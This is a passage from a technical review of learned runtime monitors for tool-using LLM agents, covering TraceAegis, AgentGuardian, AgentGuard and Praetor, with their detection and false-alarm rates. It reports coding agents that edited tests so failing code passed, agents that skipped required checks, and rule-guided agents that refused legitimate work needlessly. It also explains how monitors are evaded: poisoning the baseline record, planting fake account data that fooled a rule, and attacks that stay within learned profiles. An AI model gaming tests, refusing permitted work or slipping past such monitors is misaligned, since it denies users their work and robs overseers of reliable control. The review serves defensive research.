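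TraceAegis treats tools on the same level as interchangeable and cuts each trace into *execution units* with one tool from each level. Both traces above produce the same two units:

- keywords, recommend, orthopaedics
- keywords, recommend, psychiatry

A new trace passes the order check if all its units occur in the record. The agent may therefore send a patient to three departments even if every recorded patient needed only one. This generalisation is sensible for a clinic, but the method can also produce unintended ones. If a trace contains two tools on one level and two on the next, the algorithm produces all four pairs, including pairs of unrelated tools.

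As new traces arrive, tools can only move to earlier levels. A single trace with two tools in the opposite order therefore puts them on the same level permanently, and the monitor stops checking which comes first.

### From knee pain to a rule

A language model next reads each unit, including the arguments and responses. It names the main behaviour and extracts one set of conditions from each call. A run in which the agent records a knee complaint and suggests an orthopaedic specialist becomes the rule

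{knee pain} → orthopaedics

and another run gives {arm pain} → orthopaedics. TraceAegis groups the rules that come from the same sequence of tools, and the model merges each group into a general rule:

{knee pain, arm pain} → orthopaedics

In this step, the model is prompted to keep conditions that appear in most cases and remove outliers. This limits the influence of an unusual run but could also remove a rare symptom that belongs in orthopaedics.

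When a new trace passes the order check, the model compares the trace's conditions with those in the rules. Suppose a faulty or malicious tool sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The tools appear in a familiar order, so an order rule would accept the trace, but foot pain does not match the conditions for that department.

The comparison is deliberately loose. Two sets of conditions match if at least one item in each has a similar meaning, so "chest pain" matches "chest discomfort". An empty condition matches anything, and the prompt instructs the model to allow extra or missing items. This prevents false positives caused by wording but lets more traces pass, since one expected symptom may be enough whatever else the trace contains. Whether a trace passes also depends on which items the model classifies as similar, as well as on the text of the rule.

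### How well TraceAegis detects abnormal traces

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from the clinic agent and an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each agent has 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces. In half of the abnormal traces, the sequence of calls is new, for example because a user asked the clinic agent to search for sensitive files or because a tool's response contained injected instructions. In the other half, the sequence is familiar but its logic is wrong. For example, the clinic's server might recommend psychiatry for back pain, or a user might have the purchasing agent send a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division.

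The researchers ran TraceAegis with five language models and also had each model look for anomalies without it. Each cell in the table gives precision and then recall, in per cent. Precision is the share of reported traces that were abnormal, and recall is the share of abnormal traces that the monitor reported.

| Model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
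|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 59.2 / 76.0 | 72.2 / 93.3 | 98.1 / 34.7 | 76.7 / 71.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.5 / 77.7 | 92.7 / 97.0 | 95.5 / 49.0 | 94.0 / 93.3 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 78.8 / 58.3 | 85.7 / 94.0 | 89.3 / 39.0 | 98.9 / 86.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 87.5 / 81.8 | 91.8 / 96.7 | 96.6 / 75.3 | 88.3 / 93.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0 / 77.7 | 96.7 / 96.3 | 95.0 / 75.7 | 93.0 / 93.3 |

TraceAegis raised recall in all ten comparisons, often by a lot, but precision fell in five of them. The choice of model still matters, since more than a quarter of the clinic alarms were false with Gemma, the smallest of the five models. Every abnormal purchasing-agent trace that TraceAegis missed had a familiar sequence.

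Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. The scores are consistent with a test of 300 benign and 300 abnormal traces, which would mean that TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 flagged 10 of the 300 benign clinic traces, or 3.3%. If only one session in a thousand were abnormal, the same error rates would produce about 35 false alarms for every correct alarm.

Liu's group then tested the system on the clinic agent with parts disabled. Without the levels, DeepSeek-V3's precision fell from 96.7% to 65.0%, and GPT-OSS-120B classified only 42% of the traces correctly, which is worse than guessing. In one case, the model had merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one rule, part of which left out oncology. Language models evidently write much better rules from short, separate units.

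Surprisingly, removing the conditions did less damage. DeepSeek-V3 still caught 275 of the 300 abnormal traces. Only 150 of the 300 had new sequences, so it caught at least 125 of the 150 whose sequences were supposedly familiar. Something other than the learned conditions must have revealed these traces, possibly their length, since they average 6.6 calls and the benign ones 4.7.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. A red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, made the agent write its report before verifying the findings in some sequences, and replaced an ordinary link to code with a script in others. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 altered sequences, or 94.3%.

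The result is more convincing because the agent was in real use and the attacks came from a company's testers. But the 140 attacks are variations on two designs, which makes them weaker evidence than 140 unrelated attacks, and the result does not include a false positive rate. The agent also works through five largely fixed stages, so a change of order is easy to notice.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) lists the need for labelled templates for each scenario as a drawback of TraceAegis. TraceAegis generates its own rules, but someone has to supply traces known to be benign, and an agent with a different job needs a new set of traces.

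### Patterns and limits in AgentGuardian

A language model can compare symptoms by their meaning, but an exact test of form is safer for file paths and email addresses, because two that look almost alike may point to very different files or recipients. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns argument rules of this kind.

AgentGuardian is part of the agent's own software, so unlike a gateway, it can record the model's prompts and reasoning as well as the tool calls. Users work with the agent during a staging period, which Abaev's group assumes is free of attacks. The system then writes a separate policy for each tool of each agent. For example, a research assistant and an IT support agent may both read files, but the first needs office documents and the second needs system settings, so a shared policy would give both too much access.

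The learner works in six steps:

1. It builds a graph of permitted tool orders, with an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in a recorded run.
2. It represents each recorded call by 150 numbers. Of these, 144 encode the model's reasoning, the type of tool, the input and the result. The other six are measurements such as the time of day and the amount of text processed.
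3. It groups similar calls into clusters. "New York", "Washington" and "Chicago" might begin as three clusters and then merge into one for American cities.
4. Within each cluster, it looks for shared beginnings and endings of the inputs and drafts *regular expressions*, which are exact patterns for text. One pattern might accept any email address at the company's domain.
5. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, condenses the drafts into a small set of patterns that still covers all the legitimate inputs.
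6. It sets numeric limits from the recorded measurements, such as the longest pause between two events.

The resulting policy permits a call if

(the path to this tool is allowed) ∧ ⋁ₖ (the input matches a pattern of cluster k ∧ the measurements are within the limits of cluster k)

The symbol ⋁ₖ means that at least one cluster k must satisfy the condition in brackets. An input that fits one cluster therefore cannot pass under the looser limits of another. In the evaluation, a measurement counted as a violation only if it was more than twice its limit, except for the time of day, which had no such tolerance.

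The model's reasoning influences the clusters, but the finished rules contain only patterns and limits. AgentGuardian therefore doesn't check whether the agent had a good reason for a call, even though it recorded the reasoning during staging.

When a call violates the policy, AgentGuardian raises an alert and tells the language model in charge of the agent to interrupt its work. In critical cases it can shut the agent down.

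### Reading a learned policy

Abaev and colleagues publish a policy for an agent called Senior Data Researcher, which lists files, reads some of them and then searches the web. The policy covers its file-reading tool:

| Part of the policy | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Applies only to this agent's role and this tool action |
| Input and output tokens | Up to a maximum amount of text into and out of the language model |
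| Time | Calls between 07:33 and 20:25 |
| Relative time | Up to a maximum pause between two events |
| Duration | Up to a maximum time since the run began |
| Input patterns | Text files in the folder "Cars", and text files in the folder "AI" whose names start with "ai" and end in "-2025" |
| Control flow graph | A first call after the agent has listed the files, and repeated calls after that |

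The identifier restricts the policy to one job, as a handwritten specification would. The limits on text, pauses and duration do not restrict which file the agent opens. They can stop an agent that is stuck or has received an unusually long input, but an attacker who wants one short file has little reason to exceed them.

The time window runs from the earliest call during staging, at 07:33, to the latest. A researcher who starts at 07:30 therefore breaks the rule, and the rule does not catch an attack at noon. An administrator might well want to limit calls to working hours, but probably would not choose 07:33 as the start.

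Most of the policy's restrictions come from the input patterns, which keep the agent out of every other folder, including those that hold passwords or system files. An expert would probably have wanted the same. The second pattern includes a specific year only because of when the traces were recorded. A file from January 2026 would violate the policy, though anyone who knows the job would expect the year to change.

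The agent may need more than the two folders this policy allows. Abaev's group prints a legitimate test request that names a folder called "Cardiology", which the policy would reject, so the policies in the evaluation presumably contained more patterns.

The last part lists the whole path that must precede a call. This is stricter than the graph in the first learning step, which records only which tool directly followed which. For an agent with three tools and one usual order, the difference is small.

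### Eighteen of twenty violations

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support system, each with several agents running on GPT-4.1. For each application, they created 100 legitimate requests, using 60 to learn the policies and 40 to test them. They also tested ten malicious or misleading requests per application. AgentGuardian caught all ten for the research assistant and eight of ten for IT support, and it wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 legitimate test requests.

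AgentGuardian's detection rate was 90% (18 out of 20), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so it might miss almost a third of such requests or hardly any. The difference between the two applications could also easily be due to chance.

Even this interval is valid only if the 20 requests are a random sample of the attacks an operator should expect, and they aren't. The two published examples for the research assistant contain malformed email addresses, along with a system folder in one and the year 2028 in the other. The examples for IT support add a system command to an ordinary complaint, such as one about a slow computer. In all of these examples the suspicious text is in the user's own request, so none is an indirect prompt injection, which Abaev's group names as a main threat.

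### Who can read and correct the rules?

The two systems generalise different things. If the clinic used AgentGuardian, it would learn which symptoms and which departments are normal, but not which symptoms go with which departments. Foot pain followed by the ear, nose and throat department would pass, because both values are in the record and the tools are in the usual order. TraceAegis would probably catch this. For a file-reading tool, however, AgentGuardian's exact patterns are much better suited, because TraceAegis would need a language model to decide whether a new path was similar enough to the old ones.

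A nurse could read TraceAegis's rule for orthopaedics, notice that ankle pain is missing and add it. The effect of the change would be harder to predict, because it depends on what the matching model rates as similar to ankle pain. Few people outside software development can read AgentGuardian's regular expressions, but those who can are able to test exactly which inputs a pattern accepts. Both kinds of rule are far easier to review than Praetor's guards on free text, which consist of a point and a radius in a 384-dimensional space.

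Somebody should review the rules, because in both systems a language model writes the final version. A program can easily check that a new rule accepts everything in the record. Checking whether the rule accepts too much is harder, and examples of legitimate behaviour can never show that it does, for the reason Gold gave.

Ko's learner penalised rules that allowed too much. AgentGuardian prompts its language model for a minimal set of patterns that cover every legitimate input without needless overlap. A single pattern that accepts any text meets these requirements, and the model in effect produced one for a file-writing tool from only ten recorded samples.

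*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises a similar objection to systems in which a language model translates written requirements into formal policies. Unless somebody validates the translation, the policy isn't guaranteed to be correct, however strictly a monitor enforces it. The same is true of rules that a model derives from traces, although written requirements, unlike traces, express what somebody intended. AgentPex, the system in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), uses a language model to extract order and argument rules from the agent's instructions and tool definitions, so its rules don't depend on what the agent happened to do.

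### Learning from failures instead

All the learners so far start from normal runs, but *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which is unrelated to AgentGuardian, starts from runs that went wrong. It learns from 461 records of coding agents that misbehaved, for example by changing unrelated files or ignoring failed tests. Human reviewers had already marked one abnormal action in each record.

AgentGuard turns each of these actions into a rule with five parts. Suppose an agent had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but made a failing test pass by changing what it checks. The rule is then:

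- When: the task calls for a change to the source code, and a test exposes the bug.
- Do not: change the test to get around the failure.
- Unless: the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- Instead: fix the code and run the test again.
- Apply at: changes to the project and validation.

The method then removes duplicates. It merges a specific rule into a more general one only if the general rule doesn't restrict any additional legitimate work. The 461 findings produced 15 rules.

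Like attack signatures, these rules describe what should not happen and permit everything else. An unusual but harmless action is therefore permitted unless it matches a rule, but the rules also miss new kinds of failure. They are less brittle than a signature for a particular file name because they describe the situation as well as the action and include exceptions.

AgentGuard adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions before the agent acts, but it too has no monitoring program to check whether the agent obeys them.

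Dai and Wang evaluated the rules on 100 new tasks. Each task combined legitimate work with a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The coding agent Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without them.

| Outcome, as a share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took at least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
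| It handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| It completed all feasible legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| It refused or abandoned legitimate work needlessly | 0% | 19.3% |
| It succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The share of abnormal runs fell by 42.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.0 to 51.7), which chance is unlikely to explain. Full success rose by 13.3 points (5.3 to 21.7). The needless refusals are a real drawback, but the smaller drop in completed work could be due to chance.

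Three reviewers judged all 600 runs and agreed closely before discussing their differences. But the rules were visible in the traces, so the reviewers could tell which runs had used them, and close agreement would not remove a shared bias. The comparison also had no runs with handwritten rules or simple advice to be careful, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from learning the rules from failures. The test tasks came from the same collection as the training records, so the result applies to familiar kinds of failure in new tasks.

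In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) use a system named HARD to test what happens when attackers adapt. In each of several rounds, they run attacks against an agent, collect the traces in which the defence failed, and have a language model revise the defence. One version writes rules that block tool calls, another writes a security policy in plain text for the agent to read, and a combined version does both.

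Ruan's group tested two kinds of adaptive attack. In one, an attacking program rewrites its request in response to the agent's behaviour. In the other, it spreads a harmful goal over several requests that each look reasonable. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

| Defence | Rewritten requests | Goal spread over several requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 30.9 |
| Blocking rules | 32.5 | 26.5 |
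| Text policy | 27.7 | 4.8 |
| Both | 26.5 | 12.1 |

The blocking rules achieved very little. The reported rates for rewritten requests suggest that the test had 83 attacks. If so, the rules stopped only three more than no defence did. Ruan and colleagues suggest that such rules miss attacks whose surface form changes or whose risk is spread over time. The text policy did much better when the goal was spread over several requests, and adding blocking rules to it made the result worse. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the blocking rules dealt with the obvious attacks and so left the language model with fewer failures to learn general principles from.

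The combined version did well against fixed attacks, though the figures in the paper's text and main table differ. For direct injection, the figure is 15.4% in the text and 12.1% in the table, compared with about 66% for an undefended agent.

How well the defence works also depends heavily on which language model writes it. In a test with poisoned memory, where an attacker has planted false information in an agent's stored notes, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 63.9% of the time, and the agent completed 57.8% of its users' tasks during the attacks. With a defence written by GLM-5.2, the attack success rate fell to 13.9% and task completion rose to 85.9%. With one written by GPT-5.5, the attack success rate fell to 20.3%, but task completion also fell, to 7.2%.

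## How complete and how clean must the record of normal behaviour be?

Rules learned from normal runs can also block legitimate work when an agent has to do something that the record doesn't contain. An operator can extend the record or loosen the rules, but both usually let the agent do more.

### Gaps in the record

Dang tested Praetor on 100 harmless traces that it had not learned from. Two tasks failed because the gateway blocked a call they needed. That is 2%, though with so few traces the true rate could be from 0.2% to 7%. The gateway blocked 12 calls altogether. About two-thirds came in a rare order, and the rest had arguments slightly outside the recorded values. A blocked agent can try a different call, which may be why only two tasks failed.

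More traces filled most of the gaps. When Dang enlarged the corpus from 500 traces to 5,000, the share of harmless tasks that failed fell to 0.2%. Attack success was 2.6% with the larger corpus, compared with the earlier 2.2% for the structured workflows. The difference is small, but some increase is expected because a new trace can add transitions to the automaton and never removes any.

A larger corpus also makes Praetor's pruning less strict. A workflow that occurs once in 1,000 runs will rarely reach the minimum of three transitions in 400 training traces, but it usually will in 5,000.

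The training and test traces both came from ToolBench, so these rates measure how well one part of a collection covers another. Real users may differ more from whoever produced the record. The two universities' records of the same printing program, `lpr`, had fewer than half of their windows in common. Differences in wording alone seem to matter less. When Dang added paraphrases to the test traces at rates of 10% to 50%, at most 4.2% of tasks failed.

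AgentGuardian learned from only 60 requests per application and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 legitimate requests (10%). Abaev and colleagues report that half of these had unusually long inputs (up to five times the expected length) or processing times (up to ten times the expected value). The others followed workflows that were missing from the record.

AgentGuardian flagged six more legitimate requests because the agent's language model had invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. Abaev's group counts these separately, which is reasonable because the agent had made a mistake. But from the users' point of view, the system interrupted 14 of 80 legitimate requests.

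### Looser rules

Collecting thousands of traces takes time, so an operator may prefer to loosen the rules. Suppose again that Praetor has learned from refunds of £20 to £200 and therefore accepts anything up to £210. If it blocks a legitimate refund of £230, the operator could raise the margin from 5% to 20%, but Praetor would then accept any refund of up to £240, including fraudulent ones.

Likewise, any change that only adds traces to the permitted set can remove false positives and add false negatives, but not the reverse. For order rules, it can add many false negatives, as Praetor's results with shorter histories showed.

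A record that is too small can also make rules too loose. When Abaev's group had AgentGuardian learn patterns from 10, 30 and 60 requests, the patterns became stricter as the number of requests grew. The patterns learned from 10 randomly chosen requests accepted almost any text, so the group gave up on testing them against the remaining requests.

Praetor lists the sequences it has seen, so a short record gives a short list. AgentGuardian instead has a language model infer the general form of an input, and if ten examples have nothing in common that could serve as a restriction, the resulting pattern may accept any text. Such a pattern never rejects a legitimate input, so a low false positive rate is not enough to show that a record is adequate.

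### When the tools change

Even a complete record becomes outdated. Dang simulated this by replacing a randomly chosen fifth of an agent's tools while leaving the automaton unchanged. The share of harmless tasks that failed rose to 24%. Many of these failures were unavoidable because the automaton had no transitions for the new tools.

To reduce failures, Praetor has people review the blocked calls. It queues the approved ones and adds them to the automaton at the next scheduled update, for example overnight. After people had approved 350 sequences, the failure rate fell to 3.8%, still almost twice the original rate.

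Dang estimates that an analyst would need 8.75 hours for the reviews, or 90 seconds per sequence. That is a small workload if tools change once a year but a large one if they change every week. The estimate also seems optimistic for cases in which the analyst has to find out what the user wanted. Dang suggests that a second language model could group and summarise the blocked calls, but then the analyst would approve calls without having looked at each one.

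### Rules that wait for an approval

Hand-written rules avoid gaps in the training record, but they can still cause many false positives if the trace lacks the information they need. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action. They applied the rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging.

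The rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs by GPT-4o, or 29.3%, and 70.1% of the successful attacks. Some runs broke more than one rule:

| Action that needs an earlier approval | Harmless runs flagged | Successful attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Paying, transferring money or booking | 13.0% | 26.8% |
| Sending or sharing data | 10.6% | 27.9% |
| Changing settings or operating a device | 6.5% | 16.2% |
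| Deleting or cancelling | 4.1% | 15.9% |
| Switching off a protection | 0% | 0% |
| Any of these | 29.3% | 70.1% |

The rules flagged 19 of the 24 harmless banking runs, which made up more than half of all the harmless runs flagged. Legitimate banking tasks and attacks on banking agents both often involve moving money. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments or messages, the rules flagged only 11.1% of harmless runs, but also only 16.5% of successful attacks.

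The main cause is that each AgentDojo run has only one user message, which sets the task. The user never approves anything after that, so the rules flag every action of the listed kinds. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword search of tool names would have produced the same results.

For comparison, Kekatos's group examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the user and the agent converse. In 52.5% of these runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. The 29.3% rate therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and an agent that regularly asks for confirmation would probably cause fewer false positives. The group also ran the rules on STAC, a collection of 483 multi-step attacks, and flagged 71.8% of them. STAC has no harmless runs, so the group could not measure a false positive rate on it.

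A more specific rule did better on the banking tasks. It flagged a transfer only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the account data. False positives fell from 44% with the general payment rule to 24%, while the share of successful attacks flagged fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The specific rule compares a call with what happened earlier in the same run, as some of Ko's rules for `rdist` do.

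### Two hundred false alarms for every attack

The effect of a 2% false positive rate depends on how rare attacks are. Axelsson (2000) made this point in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is.

Let b be the share of tasks that contain an attack, d the share of attacks that the monitor detects, and f the share of harmless tasks that set off an alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is due to an attack is

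P(attack | alarm) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose that one task in 10,000 contains an attack, the monitor detects every attack, and f is 2%. Among 10,000 tasks there will be one correct alarm and about 200 false ones:

P(attack | alarm) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.005

Only about 0.5% of the alarms are attacks. The next table repeats the calculation for the false positive rates above, again with perfect detection:

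| Monitor | Harmless tasks affected | False alarms per attack | Alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praetor, 5,000 traces | 0.2% | 20 | 4.8% |
| Praetor, base corpus | 2% | 200 | 0.5% |
| Praetor, updated after tools changed | 3.8% | 380 | 0.3% |
| AgentGuardian | 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Praetor, before that update | 24% | 2,400 | 0.04% |
| Five general rules on AgentDojo | 29.3% | 2,930 | 0.03% |

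The rate of one attack in 10,000 tasks is an assumption, and an agent that reads email from strangers may be attacked far more often. If one task in 100 contained an attack, about a third of the alarms from a monitor with a 2% false positive rate would be correct.

Praetor's rows also understate the number of alarms, because Dang's measure counts failed tasks rather than blocked calls. The gateway blocked 12 calls in 100 harmless traces, so somebody who reviewed every blocked call would see about 1,200 harmless calls for each attack.

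False positive rates for single calls can be misleading too. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of calls will interrupt almost 5% of harmless ten-call tasks if its errors are independent.

Axelsson's example was a system that logs a million records a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. Even with perfect detection, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 records would make a third of the alarms false. He concluded that intrusion detection is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, rather than by how well it recognises attacks.

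In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why network operators rarely used learned anomaly detectors, although researchers had studied them extensively and machine learning worked well in other fields. Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its examples than at finding new things. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has only ordinary activity to learn from, so it can treat everything else as suspicious only if its record of that activity is nearly complete.

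They also point out that errors are unusually harmful in this field. A poor book recommendation does a shop little harm, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Network traffic also varies a great deal even without attacks. An alarm shows only that something is unusual, so the analyst still has to find out what it means.

Varied behaviour is less of a problem for an agent with one narrow job than for a whole network. Sommer and Paxson advise researchers to give a detector a narrow task, and Dang does this by limiting Praetor to structured workflows. Sommer and Paxson's other objections apply to agents with little change. False alarms may even be harder to interpret, since a trace of tool calls doesn't contain the user's request.

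### Attacks and mistakes in the record

Everything so far assumes that the recorded runs were legitimate, and Dang and Abaev's group both state this assumption explicitly. Dang acknowledges that a patient attacker could feed an agent subtly malicious inputs during the profiling period, so that the learner accepts new sequences or widens its guards. Praetor's security guarantees do not cover this case.

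A minimum count gives some protection, but only against isolated events. Abaev and colleagues suggest excluding rare inputs or having IT staff review them. Praetor prunes rare states, but not rare values from a common transition. With a single mistaken refund of £5,000 in the record, Praetor would accept refunds of up to £5,250, however many ordinary refunds the record also contained.

Dang recommends recording the agent in an isolated environment with artificial requests, where no attacker can reach it. Artificial requests are likely to leave out the unusual things that real users do, which then cause false positives. A record from live use is more complete but also more likely to contain an attack. Forrest's group faced the same choice with Unix programs, and used artificial mail messages first and real print jobs later.

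The record can also become contaminated after deployment. Praetor adds new behaviour only after a person has approved it, which prevents an attacker from widening the permitted set unnoticed. But if almost all blocked calls are harmless, reviewers who have 90 seconds for each may start to approve them by habit. If they approved an attack, it would become part of the permitted set. Dang did not test how accurate such reviews are.

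Rules that refer to earlier events in a session also depend on the record of that session, which an attacker may be able to write to. Kekatos and colleagues tested this with their rule about known recipients. Planted text that resembled account data made the monitor accept 94% of the 403 banking attacks it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust only the responses to lookups that the agent had made. After the change, none of the planted texts worked, and the rule flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who controlled the tool that answers the lookup could still deceive the monitor.

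Errors by the agent's own language model can have a similar effect. When Abaev's group used smaller models, the models' planning mistakes entered the traces, and AgentGuardian learned worse rules and detected violations less accurately. An operator who records an agent running on a cheap model to save money may therefore get a specification that permits that model's mistakes.

### Correct results without the necessary checks

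Some mistakes are hard to remove from a record because the result was correct. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels the reservation without checking when it was made. If the customer told the truth, the result is correct.

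The IBM researchers looked for such cases in a simulated airline service. They used an earlier system that turns a company's written policy into code. For every call that changes a reservation, their method runs the relevant code and records what information the code looks up. It then searches the trace for an earlier call that gave the agent the same information. If it finds none, the agent acted without a necessary check.

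Six language models each completed 200 runs. Among the runs with at least one state-changing call, the share that skipped a check and still ended correctly ranged from about 8% for Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-oss-120b to 17% for GPT-5-chat. The most common omission was changing a flight without first checking that the new one was available. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the method's results matched these labels exactly. Newer models may skip fewer checks, and the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

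Rabinovich and colleagues did not study learned specifications, so applying their result to such specifications is an inference. Suppose an operator records several hundred runs of this agent and keeps those that ended correctly. In most of these runs, the agent looks up the reservation before cancelling it, but in some it doesn't. An order learner could then permit both sequences. If a customer who booked three weeks ago later falsely claims to have booked that morning, the agent could cancel without a lookup, and the monitor would accept the cancellation because the record contains that sequence.

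Checking the results of the recorded runs would not prevent this, because the results were correct. Raising the minimum count might, but if the agent skips a check in one run out of ten, the omission is more common than many legitimate workflows. The IBM researchers could identify the omissions because they had a written policy listing the necessary checks. An operator with such a policy could turn it into rules directly and would have less need to learn them from traces.

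### Baselines in commercial products

Security companies already sell monitoring based on normal agent behaviour, which they call a baseline. In September 2026, Google offered Agent Anomaly Detection to selected customers. *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the product examines logs and traces in two stages. A fast first stage scans all sessions for statistical anomalies, and a language model then examines the unusual sessions in detail. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the first stage uses statistical and small machine-learning models, and the layered design balances coverage against cost.

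Pogorelec gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or clearly breaks a policy, but the pattern is unusual. It could be a stocktake or theft, and we can't tell which from the number of calls alone.

The second stage can greatly reduce false alarms. If the first stage flagged 2% of harmless sessions, and the language model dismissed 95% of those but no attacks, the share of alarms that were attacks would rise from 0.5% to about 9% in the earlier calculation. But the language model examines only the sessions that the first stage flags, so it cannot catch an attack that the first stage missed.

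Google's system attaches an explanation, a severity level and recommended actions to each finding. It also gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. A stocktake can be a true anomaly, so a high score does not mean that an attack is likely. Google is also working on letting customers define their own anomalies, in plain language and fixed rules, and test the definitions on past traffic. These definitions would add some of the knowledge about intended behaviour that a baseline lacks.

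Google combines the baseline with signature-based detection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, a separate system looks for known signs of attack, such as connections to internet addresses with a bad reputation.

In April 2026, the security company Exabeam extended its baselines to Google's agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Exabeam uses logs of who used an agent, when, from where and with which tools, and how this changed over time. Older systems record much the same facts about employees. Such logs could show that somebody has started using an agent at night, but they are less suited to detecting that an agent sent an email without first writing a summary.

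Many organisations have no baseline for their agents. In a survey by Abnormal AI, about half of the respondents said they kept one, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Nearly half called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. These ratings are opinions and don't show how well any baseline detects attacks. Abnormal AI also has an interest in the subject, because it sells behavioural security software.

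*Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) also cites a security chief who described AI activity on a virtual machine that lasted only 30 seconds. A program may create an agent for a single job and then delete it. Such an agent has no history of its own, so its baseline has to come from other agents that did similar work.

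## What do learned rules miss when injected instructions stay within them?

Even with a complete and clean record, a monitor accepts any harmful run whose trace its rules permit, just as Ko's monitor would have accepted a change to another user's password. Dang calls such an attack on an agent a within-profile exploit and compares it to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker misuses a program by chaining pieces of its own code.

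Suppose the customer-service agent can also pay refunds, and Praetor has learned from refunds of £20 to £200. An injected instruction in a ticket could do harm in several ways without disturbing the usual order of calls:

- The agent emails an address that never occurred in the record. An order rule accepts this, but an argument rule may catch it.
- The agent refunds £200 to a customer to whom the company owes £20. The order and the amount are both normal, so the monitor accepts the call.
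- The agent makes all the right calls and then tells the customer something false.

Published tests mostly cover unfamiliar arguments. They contain much less about normal arguments that serve the wrong purpose, and very little about false answers.

### A familiar order with unfamiliar arguments

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a clinic patient with foot pain is sent to the ear, nose and throat department. The order of calls, the symptom and the department are all familiar, and only the combination is new. TraceAegis can detect it because its rules connect symptoms with departments.

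The table breaks down TraceAegis's misses in their benchmark by type, out of 150 abnormal traces each, and by the language model that wrote and applied the rules:

| Model | Clinic, new sequence | Clinic, familiar sequence | Purchasing, new sequence | Purchasing, familiar sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 7 | 13 | 0 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 10 | 8 | 0 | 41 |
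| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis missed 13% to 57% of the traces with familiar sequences. This may be because the clinic's server supplies a fixed list of symptom keywords, whereas employees may want to buy almost anything. The record can cover most orthopaedic symptoms but only a fraction of the equipment division's goods, so for purchases the model more often has to judge whether a new item resembles the recorded ones. The models did far worse without the learned rules, and GPT-OSS-120B missed 137 of these 150 traces.

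In the clinic, four of the five models missed more new sequences than familiar ones, even though TraceAegis checks sequences mechanically. The traces with new sequences averaged 3.4 calls, compared with 4.7 for benign traces, so some may have been runs that stopped early and contained only familiar units.

Liu and colleagues produced the traces with familiar sequences by slightly altering ordinary tasks or tool responses. They did not choose the errors to be hard to notice, and an attacker who knew the rules would be unlikely to make one as obvious as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The miss rates for deliberate attacks are therefore probably higher than the rates measured for these arbitrary errors.

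A test of Praetor has a similar limitation. Dang generated 1,000 payloads that tried to steal data through several calls and checked them against the customer-service automaton. Only 14 (1.4%) happened to follow a permitted order. In a simulation with the agent, all 14 failed because the guards on text arguments rejected their contents.

Fourteen attempts are too few to show that the guards are reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 23.2%. The upper limit is the rate p at which 14 failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time:

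(1 − p)¹⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.232

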